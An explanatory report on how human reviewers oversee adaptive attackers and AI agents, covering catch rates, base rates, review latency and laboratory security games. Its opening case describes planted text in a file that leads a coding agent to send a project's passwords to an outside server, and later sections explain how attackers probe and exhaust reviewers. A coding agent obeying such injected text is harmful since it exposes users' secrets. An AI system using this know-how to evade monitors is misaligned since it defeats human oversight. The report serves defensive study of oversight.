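# Human oversight of adaptive attacks at machine speed

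## Adaptive attackers, human monitors and the arithmetic of review

Human oversight of a computer system means that people watch what the system does, or approve it in advance, and step in when something looks harmful. Security teams have worked this way for decades, reading alarms about possible break-ins. People now also oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools, such as running commands, to reach a goal. Oversight is harder when attackers change their behaviour in response to the people watching, and when harmful steps happen at machine speed, finishing before a person could read and judge them.

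A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. Before the agent changes a file or runs a command, it shows a permission prompt and waits for approval. The coding agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, work this way. The programmer approves listing a folder, running the tests and installing a package. But an outsider has planted text in a file the agent has read, directing it to send the project's passwords to a server. The thirty-first prompt contains the command to send them, and it looks much like the thirtieth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a staged version of this situation, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt with a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers.

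That prompt poses three difficulties. The outsider may have learned from earlier refusals what this programmer looks for. Prompts may also arrive faster than anyone can read them. And because hostile prompts are rare, a programmer who habitually approves them all will be right nearly every time. Hostile prompts were also rare in the vendor's test, but the test did not include an attacker who learned from refusals.

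### Attackers who respond and attackers who do not

A fixed attacker follows a plan set in advance, such as sending the same forged invoice to every address. A random attacker picks its moves with fixed probabilities, whatever the defender does. An adaptive attacker chooses its next move based on what the defender has done.

*Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) compares adaptive and non-adaptive attackers in a two-player game. In each round the attacker either hacks or does nothing, and the defender either watches the network or does not. The random attacker hacks half the time. The minimax attacker plays the mix of moves that gives it the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. With this game's payoffs, it hacks with probability 2/15, and the defender loses 1⅓ points a round on average whether she watches or not. Both attackers keep these probabilities fixed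 whatever the defender does. The adaptive attacker counts the defender's past choices, uses the counts to estimate what she will do next, and plays the best reply to that estimate.

Computer scientists who study learning from repeated choices make the same distinction formally. In round $t$ the defender takes action $x_t$ and incurs a loss $f_t$ set by the adversary. Against an "oblivious" adversary, the loss depends only on $x_t$. Against an adaptive one, it can depend on the whole history, $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves that no learning rule does well against every adaptive adversary. Any rule opens with some action $y$ with a probability $p$ above zero. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round, it assigns the full loss of 1 if the first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The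 learner's expected loss is therefore about $p$ per round, and nothing it learns later can reduce that, although opening with a different action and repeating it would have incurred no loss.

That adversary has unlimited memory. If its reactions depend only on the last few moves, Arora and colleagues show that a learner can catch up by repeating each choice for more rounds than the adversary remembers, long enough to see how it reacts. These are worst-case theorems about algorithms, so how well people do against real attackers has to be studied empirically.

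An environment can also change with no attacker in it. Card spending shifts every December, software updates alter normal network traffic, and a detector tuned in spring gets worse by autumn. Such an environment is non-stationary, meaning that its pattern changes over time, so past experience can mislead. Retraining on recent data usually restores the detector's performance. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained why retraining works less well against an opponent. Methods for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the detector itself. The paper's main example is spam, where early filters worked well until senders learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Once the filters caught up, senders found other tricks.

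*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three characteristics of adversarial drift: only the malicious items change, how they change depends on which detector the defender has deployed, and the change matters only if it makes that detector do worse. The paper also describes an end state in which the attacker has learned enough to imitate harmless items perfectly. Retraining on the old features is then useless, and someone has to find new things to measure. All three characteristics can also apply when the detector is a person. For example, if a reviewer refuses every command containing the word "delete", an attacker has a good reason to write the next one without it.

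### Gates, switches and audits

A human monitor is a person who watches activity or reviews requests and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human monitors by their causal role. A monitor is a gate if the system cannot act without their approval, and a switch if it runs by default unless they stop it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, whereas a thirty-second window to veto is a switch, even if the two screens look nearly identical. Someone who audits the logs afterwards can change the system's future actions but not those it has already taken.

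Baum and Laux draw the last distinction by asking whether the person can act before the output takes effect, which depends little on elapsed time. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for review passes this test. A car's emergency braking fails it because the braking is over before the driver could correct it, though someone can still set its sensitivity in advance.

Human review can miss harms at each of these points. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. An operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person can no longer prevent it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that intervening in every action destroys the autonomy people wanted the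 agent for, and that reviewing patterns afterwards is too coarse for harms that show a pattern only once they have happened.

Working systems therefore mix the roles. In *PegasusAI Studio*, the agent can edit files inside the user's own project folders without a prompt, but it always needs approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, since a change to its own settings could loosen its permissions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on the control of robots, describes five modes, including one that requires approval only in high-risk situations and one in which the operator takes over the controls. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits and drafted plans with the agent before it started. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, leans towards the role of stopping the system, since it requires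 that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, override its output and halt it safely.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that the user of an agent, like the programmer in the opening case, is pursuing a goal of her own while overseeing the agent. A guard's only job is to monitor, so results about guards may not apply to users, or the reverse.

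### Catch rates, false alarms and the threshold

In any role, the reviewer decides whether to stop each item or let it pass, and can err by passing a hostile item or stopping a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of hostile items that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets pass. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops. A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who stops every item will catch all the hostile ones.

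Detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use for radar operators and X-ray readers alike, ties the two rates together. Each item leaves an impression of suspicion, stronger or weaker. Hostile items leave stronger impressions on average, but the two spreads overlap, and the reviewer stops whatever exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. When both spreads are bell curves of equal width,

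$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a $d'$ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. She can catch more by lowering her threshold, at the price of more false alarms, without having become any better at telling the two kinds apart. Only a higher $d'$ improves both rates at once.

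Then comes the base rate, the share of all items that are hostile. Call it $b$, the catch rate $H$ and the false alarm rate $F$. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}.$$

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them hostile, and the reviewer has the 90% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate just given. She stops 9 of the 10 hostile actions and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of her roughly 509 alarms are real, which is fewer than 2 in 100. Most people would guess a far higher share from those rates.

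Moving her threshold does not solve this problem. In the table, her sensitivity stays at 2.93 and only the level of suspicion she needs before she stops something changes.

| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Hostile actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 9.8 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 7.3 | 100 | 6.8% |
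| 0.1% | 43% | 4.3 | 10 | 30% |

By the time 3 alarms in 10 are real, more than half the attacks get through.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Lowering the catch rate to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the stricter setting, so he concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records and there is no reason for break-ins to increase at the same rate.

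Axelsson knew of no experiments in computer security on how operators respond to an alarm that is usually wrong. He drew instead on studies of power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an analysis of how to respond to such alarms, notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them makes the detector worthless.

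### Two limits that speed imposes

Everything so far would hold at any speed. At machine speed, oversight is also limited by how much people can review and how quickly they can stop something.

Throughput is the easier problem to see. Suppose a careful look at a permission prompt takes 40 seconds, so one person can review 90 an hour, and the agents she oversees raise 120. The backlog grows by 30 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 240 prompts are waiting, which is two hours and forty minutes of work, and the queue keeps growing as long as prompts arrive faster than she can review them. If the agents must wait for her approval, they stall, and she is tempted to give each prompt 30 seconds, or five. If they act without waiting and she can only stop them, the unread actions have already taken effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce intermediate steps faster than users can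 meaningfully review them, but they don't give a rate. A second reviewer would fix the shortage in this example, because two people could handle 180 prompts an hour. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At two minutes each, the 509 alarms in the earlier example would take about 17 hours.

Latency is less forgiving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and each step takes time. For a person acting as a switch, the condition is

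$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose an agent starts copying 2,000 megabytes of files to an outside server at 50 megabytes a second, which takes 40 seconds. If an alarm appears after 10 seconds, the monitor needs 45 seconds to read and judge it, and the stop command takes 5, then the stop comes at 60 seconds, 20 seconds after the copying has finished. Adding more monitors would not change that, and even with an instant alarm the stop would come at 50 seconds, still too late. But capping outgoing transfers at 20 megabytes a second would stretch the copying to 100 seconds, and the same monitor would stop it with 800 megabytes still uncopied. Security firms measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to the next machine, for this reason.

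An approval gate does not have to meet the latency condition, because the harm cannot begin until a person approves the action, but it reduces throughput. This tradeoff explains much of the disagreement about where to place human reviewers.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose the 90% catch rate is an average over ten equally common kinds of attack, with the reviewer catching 99% of nine kinds and 9% of the tenth. An attacker who spreads its attempts evenly gets 10 in 100 through, but one who has found the tenth kind and uses only that gets 91 in 100 through. The reviewer is equally good at catching each kind in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of attacks, which the attacker chooses.

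An attacker can find the gap quickly, since trying each kind of attack once gives about a 92% chance of getting at least one past this reviewer. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a systematic version of this search against automated detectors. The attacker starts from one sample, sends variations further and further from it, notes which ones the detector accepts, and then blends those into a large set of new attacks. Dalvi and colleagues model an attacker who looks for the smallest set of changes that makes a malicious item pass, and makes them only if the value of success outweighs their drawbacks. For example, a spammer will not disguise an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

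The defender's best hope here is that getting caught has consequences for the attacker. In the ten-kinds example, about nine of the ten probes are caught, and a reviewer who shuts the account after the first leaves the attacker little to learn from. The search is far more dangerous where attackers can probe anonymously or without penalty, or where nobody connects one refusal with the next.

An attacker can also choose a time when reviewers are less alert. Axelsson repeats old security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms will be slacker about a real one. A reviewer's average performance over a whole day doesn't measure their performance at the hour an attacker would pick.

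A rate therefore describes only the set of attacks it was measured on. Anthropic cautions against treating its automated reviewer's miss rate on attacks built to find failures as the rate on real traffic. Likewise, a low miss rate on ordinary traffic does not predict the rate once someone starts looking for weaknesses.

### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory games can show how well people do against an opponent who learns, and how quickly they relearn when the opponent changes, but attacks in these games are usually frequent and the next round waits for the player. Attention experiments include rare signals, fast events and long watches, but the signals don't adapt to the watcher. Tests with AI-generated text, voices and images measure sensitivity, meaning whether people can tell hostile items from harmless ones at all. Trials in which people approve an agent's actions come closest to the case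 of the programmer and the thirty-first prompt, though the experimenter normally picks the harmful command in advance. Records from security teams and incidents cover real attackers working at full speed, but they can't give a true catch rate because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed. For automated reviewers, and for schemes that divide the work between programs and people, testers can measure both error rates directly, but only for the attacks they thought to include.

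## Games that pit people against random, fixed and adaptive attackers

Moisan and Gonzalez recruited 927 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and had each of them defend against a computer program for 100 rounds. About a third of the players faced the random attacker, a third the minimax attacker and a third the adaptive one. Within each third, the researchers varied how much players knew about the outcome of a hack, which made nine groups of 99 to 110 people.

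Players began with 200 points and received money for the points they had left. They knew that their opponent's goal was to take as many points as possible, but not how it chose its moves or how many rounds they would play. The two choices were labelled A and B on the screen, because names like "hack" and "surveil" might have pushed people towards one of them. After every round, players saw what both sides had chosen and the resulting points.

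### Solving the game

These are the defender's points, on average, for each combination of moves:

| | Attacker hacks | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches | +3 | −2 |
| Defender stays idle | −10 | 0 |

The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The −2 is the defender's payoff for watching when nothing happens. The +3 is her average payoff for watching when there is a hack, because she loses 10 points in the 35% of hacks that still succeed and earns 10 in the 65% that fail.

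Neither choice is safe if she sticks to it. A defender who always watches loses 2 points a round to an attacker who does nothing, and one who never watches loses 10 a round to an attacker who always hacks. So she has to mix the two. If she watches with probability $s$, the attacker can expect

$$\text{hack: } -3s + 10(1-s) = 10 - 13s, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 2s.$$

When $s = 2/3$, hacking and doing nothing both earn the attacker 4/3 of a point a round. The attacker can earn more than 4/3 by hacking if she watches less often, or by doing nothing if she watches more often. Watching two-thirds of the time therefore limits her losses most.

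We can find the attacker's mix the same way. If it hacks with probability $h$, the defender can expect $3h - 2(1-h) = 5h - 2$ from watching and $-10h$ from staying idle. These are equal when $h = 2/15$, where both are −4/3. Over 100 rounds she loses about 133 of her 200 points and keeps 66.7. She watches two rounds in three, but hacks come in only about two rounds in fifteen, so most of the rounds she watches contain no hack.

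Either side can guarantee an expected final score of 66.7 for the defender. A defender who watches at random two-thirds of the time can expect that score against any attacker. Against the minimax attacker, every defender can expect it, even one who never watches. The random attacker is easier to beat. It hacks half the time, so watching earns an average of half a point a round and staying idle loses 5. The best reply is to watch every round, for an expected final score of 250.

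### Beating an attacker that counts

The adaptive attacker follows a rule from 1951 that game theorists call fictitious play. It flips a coin in the first round. After that, it hacks if the defender has watched in less than two-thirds of the rounds so far, the threshold calculated above, and does nothing if the share is higher.

This attacker gives all past rounds equal weight and ignores their order. A defender who works that out can keep the same count and know the attacker's next move. The table assumes the attacker does nothing when the share is exactly two-thirds.

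| Round | Past rounds watched | Attacker's move | Defender's best reply | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | coin flip | watch | 0.5 on average |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | does nothing | idle | 0 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | hacks | watch | +3 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | does nothing | idle | 0 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | hacks | watch | +3 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | hacks | watch | +3 |
| 7 | 4 of 6 | does nothing | idle | 0 |

From round 4, the defender repeats the pattern of idle, watch, watch. She is idle exactly when the attacker holds off and watching exactly when it hacks. She earns 3 points in 65 of the 100 rounds. Together with the half point from the first round, this raises her score from 200 to 395.5, the maximum that Moisan and Gonzalez give. A defender can expect far less against the random attacker.

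The pattern is dangerous against a better opponent, though. An attacker that noticed the order of her moves would hack only in the idle round, taking 14 points every three rounds, or about 467 over the whole game. If she instead watched at random two-thirds of the time, she would lose 133. She has to judge how sophisticated her opponent is before she gives up the safe mix, and Moisan and Gonzalez's players had only their own results to judge by.

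### Which attacker was hardest

| Attacker | Best attainable score | Average score | Shortfall | Share of the possible gain above 66.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 66.7 | 67 | none | no gain possible |
| Random | 250 | 156 | 94 | 49% |
| Adaptive | 395.5 | 132 | 264 | 20% |

The minimax attacker was the hardest measured by damage, taking about 133 points from the average player, while the adaptive attacker took 68 and the random one 44. The adaptive attacker was the hardest by a wide margin measured by how far people fell below what was possible. The last column compares players with a defender who uses the safe mix and never learns about her opponent. People captured about half of what learning could have added against the random attacker, but only a fifth against the adaptive one.

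The 2017 paper's title calls adaptive attackers more challenging than random ones, which is true on both measures. However, the difference in points (156 versus 132) is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many people who faced the adaptive attacker did better than many who faced the random one.

Every way of playing against the minimax attacker in Moisan and Gonzalez's study yields the same expected score, so people can't exploit it. Players reached the best attainable score against it because any strategy would have done so on average, and this group's result therefore doesn't measure skill. This makes Moisan and Gonzalez's claims about the minimax attacker harder to accept. They describe it as easy for people to exploit, and their abstract lists it with the random attacker as the two that people defended against best.

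The shortfall against the adaptive attacker also needs careful reading, because it is measured from 395.5, the score of someone who knows the attacker's rule from the start and counts without error for 100 rounds. A person with a few minutes and no hint could not be expected to do that. Points lost are a better guide to which attacker a security team should fear, and by that measure this adaptive attacker was weak. It would have done better playing the minimax mix without adapting.

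### Watching the right amount at the wrong moments

Players who faced the adaptive attacker watched in 67% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The share is two-thirds in the safe random mix and almost exactly that in the winning pattern, so these players didn't lose points by watching too little or too much. A defender who watches two-thirds of the time in random order can expect 66.7 points, while one who follows the winning pattern gets 395.5. Players averaged 132, so they found some of the pattern, but not much.

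Players also switched between the two choices too rarely. The winning pattern switches in two of every three rounds, but players switched in only 36%. This was still more often than against the minimax attacker (20%) or the random one (14%). The share of rounds they spent watching showed no trend over the 100 rounds.

Moisan and Gonzalez suspected that some players were trying to be unpredictable, so they counted "runs", unbroken stretches of the same choice. A sequence with far more or far fewer runs than coin-flipping would produce is unlikely to be random. Among players who knew the payoffs exactly, 26% of those facing the adaptive attacker failed this test for randomness in the first 50 rounds, compared with 55% against the minimax attacker and 63% against the random one. Moisan and Gonzalez infer that the players facing the adaptive attacker first tried to hide their intentions and later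 discovered the value of regular alternation. That seems plausible, but passing the test doesn't show that players meant to be random, since a confused player might also pass.

Players made simpler mistakes against the random attacker. They watched in 82% of rounds when they should have watched in all of them. They lost an average of 5.5 points in each idle round, and the 18 idle rounds account for their whole shortfall of 94 points. They did learn to watch more as the game went on. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to make the same choice every time because an opponent could easily take advantage of it. That reluctance would be sensible against a real adversary, but an attacker who chooses at random can't exploit a predictable player.

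### When outcomes are uncertain

The adaptive attacker's advantage over the random one depended on the payoffs. In the "certain" version of the game, watching a hack always earned 3 points, and players knew it. In the "risky" version it earned 10 or lost 10, and players knew the odds. In the "uncertain" version the odds were the same, but players didn't know them. The average payoff was the same in all three versions, so the best strategies were too.

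With certain payoffs, people did about equally well against the two attackers, averaging 163 points against the adaptive one and 159 against the random one. Against the adaptive attacker, the average fell to 124 in the risky version and 107 in the uncertain one. Against the random attacker, uncertainty had no statistically significant effect, and players averaged roughly 170 in the risky version and 140 in the uncertain one, as estimated from the overall averages. With around 100 people in each group and scores this spread out (the standard deviation was 104 points for the uncertain group facing the adaptive attacker), differences of 20 or 30 points could easily be partly chance. The interaction between attacker and uncertainty, which the paper's main conclusion depends on, is statistically significant but explains only about 1% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% for the type of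 attacker.

Most of the fall against the adaptive attacker came between the certain and the risky versions, where players still knew all the odds. That suggests the noise in the results hurt them more than not knowing the probabilities did. Against a random attacker, watching is right in every round, so an unlucky loss of 10 points does no further harm if the player keeps watching. Against the adaptive attacker, she is trying to find a pattern, and the noise could hide it, because she still loses 10 points on more than a third of the hacks she correctly watches for. Players also switched less in the uncertain version (31% of rounds) than in the certain one (44%), which moved them further from the winning pattern.

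Moisan and Gonzalez propose software that would replace uncertain outcomes with a single estimated value, so that a security analyst could treat the situation as if she knew it fully. But in the certain version of the game, players saw a fixed value and also received exactly that value every time. Even if software showed an analyst that a response is worth 3 points on average, the response would still fail a third of the time. Her position is closer to that of players in the risky version, who saw the odds and still did worse than players in the certain version. Someone would also need to estimate the odds, and they concede that such precise information is hard to get in practice.

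### People as the attackers

Moisan and Gonzalez also argued that, because people coped well with a random opponent, defences that rely on randomness may work less well against human attackers than defences that adapt. Their experiment couldn't test this because all the players were defenders. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues later tested it in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms* (2019), in which 304 people recruited on the same website each played the attacker for 50 rounds against one of three automated defences.

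Each player saw a network of five machines and could attack one of them or pass. Some were honeypots, decoys that look like real targets and are meant to catch intruders. A player who attacked a real machine gained the points printed above it, from 10 to 20, and one who attacked a honeypot lost the points printed below it, from 5 to 20. The defence had a budget of 40 for honeypots and could rearrange them before every round. Players learned only the result of their own attack, so they never saw where the other honeypots were.

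The fixed defence always protected the two most valuable machines. An attacker who noticed could take 15 points a round from either of two others, for 750 over the game. The second defence chose at random among four arrangements, with probabilities that are optimal, according to game theory, against a perfectly rational attacker in a single round. One machine, worth 15 points, was a honeypot only about 30% of the time, so the best plan was to attack it every round, even after a loss. That plan earns about 8.9 points a round, or 447 over the game.

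The adaptive defence tracked the average reward it had received from turning each machine into a honeypot, and added a bonus for machines it had tried less often. In each round it chose the combination with the highest total within its budget. A machine that had just caught an attacker therefore became more likely to be a honeypot again. The program did not model an opponent, but its rewards depended on the attacker's moves, so its honeypots followed the attacker around the network.

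| Defence | Best attainable score | Average score | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 750 | 612 | 675 | −375 | 750 |
| Random mix | 447 expected | 248 | 290 | −185 | 570 |
| Adaptive | depends on play | 173 | 160 | −85 | 640 |

The adaptive defence gave away the fewest points, and Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that it was the hardest for people to learn. Its advantage over the random mix took at least 20 rounds to appear, and an attacker who needed only one or two successes would already have succeeded by then.

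Players' switching between machines supports the conclusion. Moving on after hitting a honeypot helps against the adaptive defence, because the same machine is then more likely to be a honeypot again, but it doesn't help against the random mix. Players switched after a honeypot about equally often in both cases, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference. They were right to keep moving after successful attacks on the adaptive defence, but their scores suggest that they rarely moved to the right machine.

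It's less clear that people fell further short of the best possible score. The best machine to attack changes as the adaptive defence learns, and the study gives no maximum score. It does give scores for simple programs that played the same game. One repeated its choice after a win and picked another machine at random after a loss. It averaged 292 points against the adaptive defence, compared with 173 for people. Another used Thompson sampling, a method that makes a random guess about each machine, weighted by experience, and attacks whichever looks best. It averaged 332 points, so people got at most 52% of the attainable score, compared with 55% of the maximum against the random mix. Those two figures are close, but the maximum against the adaptive defence could be much higher than 332, so the comparison is inconclusive.

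People scored only about half as much against this adaptive defence as a program of a few lines could, so a defence that works well against human attackers may work much less well against automated ones. The program whose scores came closest to people's used instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling the outcomes of similar past situations. It averaged 199, though the researchers had tuned it to the human data.

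The players didn't need to know anything about computer security. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a workshop version of the study, defends this choice on two grounds. The game assumes that any attack on a real machine succeeds, so every player in effect has an expert's technical skill and only has to decide where to strike. The paper also argues that experts make that decision with the same basic reasoning as anyone else. That may be true of memory and attention, but an experienced intruder would also have ideas about where defenders usually put honeypots and could examine a machine before attacking it, neither of which the game allows.

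### Simulated attackers and newer games

Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023), in *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, replaced the human attacker with a program built to learn like a person. They were studying adversary emulation, which tests a network's defences by imitating a known threat. Specialists usually design the attack by hand, which is expensive and makes the result depend on their judgement of the network. Du and colleagues compared an attacker that used instance-based learning with an efficient one that followed a carefully designed, fixed plan. Both tried to reach an operational server in a simulated network. The learning attacker could be harder to defend against than the fixed one.

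The "defenders" in that paper's subtitle were simulated, and no people took part in the comparison. The results support the idea that an attacker who learns can do better than one following a well-made plan that never changes, at least against some automated defences. They don't show whether a human monitor would find the learning attacker harder to stop. A person might recognise a fixed plan after seeing it a few times, which would widen the gap between the two attackers, or might be too slow to stop either.

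More recent studies have used larger tasks instead of repeating the 2017 game. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people defend a six-machine network against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error. Yang (2025) describes experiments in which 61 people attacked a simulated business network while the defence tried to slow them down by triggering cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in human judgement. This task is more realistic than a choice between A and B, but the experiments tested whether a defender can manipulate an attacker's thinking and didn't compare adaptive opponents with random ones. The finding that people do worse against adaptive attackers than random ones therefore still depends heavily on the 2017 experiment. The 2019 study supports it from the attacker's side, but Gonzalez is an author of both papers and of the 2023 simulation,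 and the US Army Research Laboratory funded the two human experiments under the same agreement.

### From the game to a human monitor

Players in these games never have to recognise an attack, which is the biggest difference from real oversight. In the 2017 experiment, a player decides whether to watch, and watching stops 65% of hacks regardless of her skill or care. She never has to tell a suspicious command from a harmless one, so the game measures how well people time their attention, not how often they would catch attacks or raise false alarms as reviewers. The results apply fairly directly to someone who chooses which of an agent's actions to spot-check, but much less to someone who must approve every permission prompt.

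Players also got far better feedback than most monitors do, because they found out about every hack, including those that happened while they were idle. A programmer who approves a hostile command may not learn of it for weeks, if ever, and so would have trouble estimating how often attacks happen, let alone spotting a pattern in them. The random attacker also hacked in half of all rounds, which gave players plenty of practice. Both the full feedback and the frequent attacks probably helped players do better than people would outside the laboratory.

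The effect of using untrained players is harder to judge. They spent about five minutes on the task, or roughly three seconds a round, and earned 88 cents on average. Trained analysts might think harder and would bring knowledge of real attackers, and Moisan and Gonzalez call for studies with experts. But analysts also get tired over a long shift, and five minutes is too short for fatigue to matter. The experiment also didn't test defense at machine speed, since the attacker waited for the player in every round.

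Fictitious play is about as simple as an adaptive attacker can be, and a person could beat it with pencil and paper. Real attackers can take order and timing into account, and they can change their approach altogether. Moisan and Gonzalez's players faced the same opponent for all 100 rounds, but the minimax group's results suggest how a change might hurt. Those players watched in more than 65% of rounds at first and in only 44% by round 20. They lost no points by watching less, because the minimax attacker never reacts. If an attacker had hacked just as rarely for 20 rounds and then hacked every time, they would have lost about 4.3 points a round after the switch, more than three times the minimax rate, until they noticed the change.

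## How defenders learn an attacker's strategy and relearn it when it changes

Once a defender has learned an attacker's habits, the attacker can make that knowledge useless by changing them. The defender's losses then depend on how quickly she gives up the old belief. Psychologists mainly model this kind of learning either as recalling individual past outcomes or as keeping a running estimate and adjusting it after each outcome. The two models make different predictions about whether a long spell of predictable attacks makes a later change harder to learn.

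### Choosing by remembered outcomes

Instance-based learning is the theory behind the program that came closest to human scores in the honeypot game. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) describes its current form. The theory treats experience as a store of separate memories, or "instances", each combining a situation, an action and its outcome. A person facing a new choice recalls similar situations, uses them to estimate what each available action is worth, and takes the best one. The result becomes another memory. If she remembers nothing similar, she uses a rule of thumb.

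How easily a memory comes to mind is its activation:

$$A_i = \ln \sum_{t'} (t-t')^{-d} + \text{similarity} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $t$ is the current round and $t'$ runs over the earlier rounds in which the same action had the same outcome. Each occurrence adds to the sum, so frequent outcomes are easier to recall. An occurrence adds less as it ages, at a rate set by the decay $d$, which is usually 0.5. The similarity term lowers the activation of memories from situations unlike the present one, and the noise makes recall vary from moment to moment.

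Activation determines the probability of retrieving each memory of an action, and the value of the action is the average of its remembered outcomes $x_i$, weighted by those probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}, \qquad V = \sum_i P_i\, x_i.$$

$V$ is the blended value. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most active memory dominates, and modellers often set it to $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise parameter.

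Suppose a defender can protect either a mail server or a file server in each round. She scores 10 if the attacker goes for the one she chose and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker goes for the mail server in rounds 1 to 6 and then switches to the file server. So far she has tried the file server in rounds 4 and 7 and protected the mail server in the other six. This is her memory as she chooses in round 9, with a noise parameter of 0.25 to set the temperature, but with the noise itself and the similarity term left out to keep the sums short:

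| Memory | Rounds ago | Sum | Activation | Retrieval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server, 10 points | 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 | 2.22 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Mail server, 0 points | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10% |
| File server, 10 points | 2 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 79% |
| File server, 0 points | 5 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 21% |

The blended value is 9.0 for the mail server and 7.9 for the file server, so the defender protects the mail server again, although the attacker left it two rounds ago and her latest attempt there failed. After she fails again, the mail server's value in round 10 is 6.1 and the file server's is 7.3, so she moves to the file server.

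The result doesn't depend much on the temperature. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) sets it to 1, about three times the value used here. At that temperature, the values in round 9 would be 6.9 and 6.1, and she would still switch in round 10.

A longer history of success slows the defender's relearning. If she protects the mail server successfully 10 times in a row and then keeps failing, it takes 5 failures before failure comes to mind more easily than success. After 50 successes it takes 21 failures, and after 100 it takes 39. According to the theory, an attacker could gain by behaving predictably for a while before the attack that matters.

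Cranford and colleagues' model also stores its predictions alongside the actual outcomes. It later retrieves those predictions as if they were experience, so a belief can strengthen itself. They tested the model on 290 people who played the attacker. Of these, 194 received warnings that a computer was being monitored, and some of the warnings were bluffs. Those who received warnings attacked in about 80% of trials, whereas a perfectly rational attacker would have attacked in 33%. The model reproduced their decisions closely. This supports the theory as an account of people in a security game, but each round had a fixed pattern of monitoring, so the experiment didn't test how people recover from a change.

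### Learning to stop a direct attacker

*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) studied how 120 people recruited on Mechanical Turk learned to defend a simulated network of seven machines. The attacker entered through the staff computers and worked its way towards the server that ran the company's operations. The defender lost points for every machine the attacker fully controlled. At each step, the defender could monitor the whole network or choose one machine to analyse, clear of malicious software, or restore.

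Each person faced one of two attackers for seven episodes of 25 steps. "Beeline" had information about the network and went straight for the critical server. "Meander" lacked this information and tried to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

| Average per episode | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points a passive defender would lose | 160 | 100 |
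| Disruptions of the critical server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps taken to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Beeline did more damage by every measure. But against each attacker, people lost 35% of what a passive defender would have lost. The difference in points therefore matches the difference in how much harm the two attackers could do, and doesn't show that people defended less well against Beeline.

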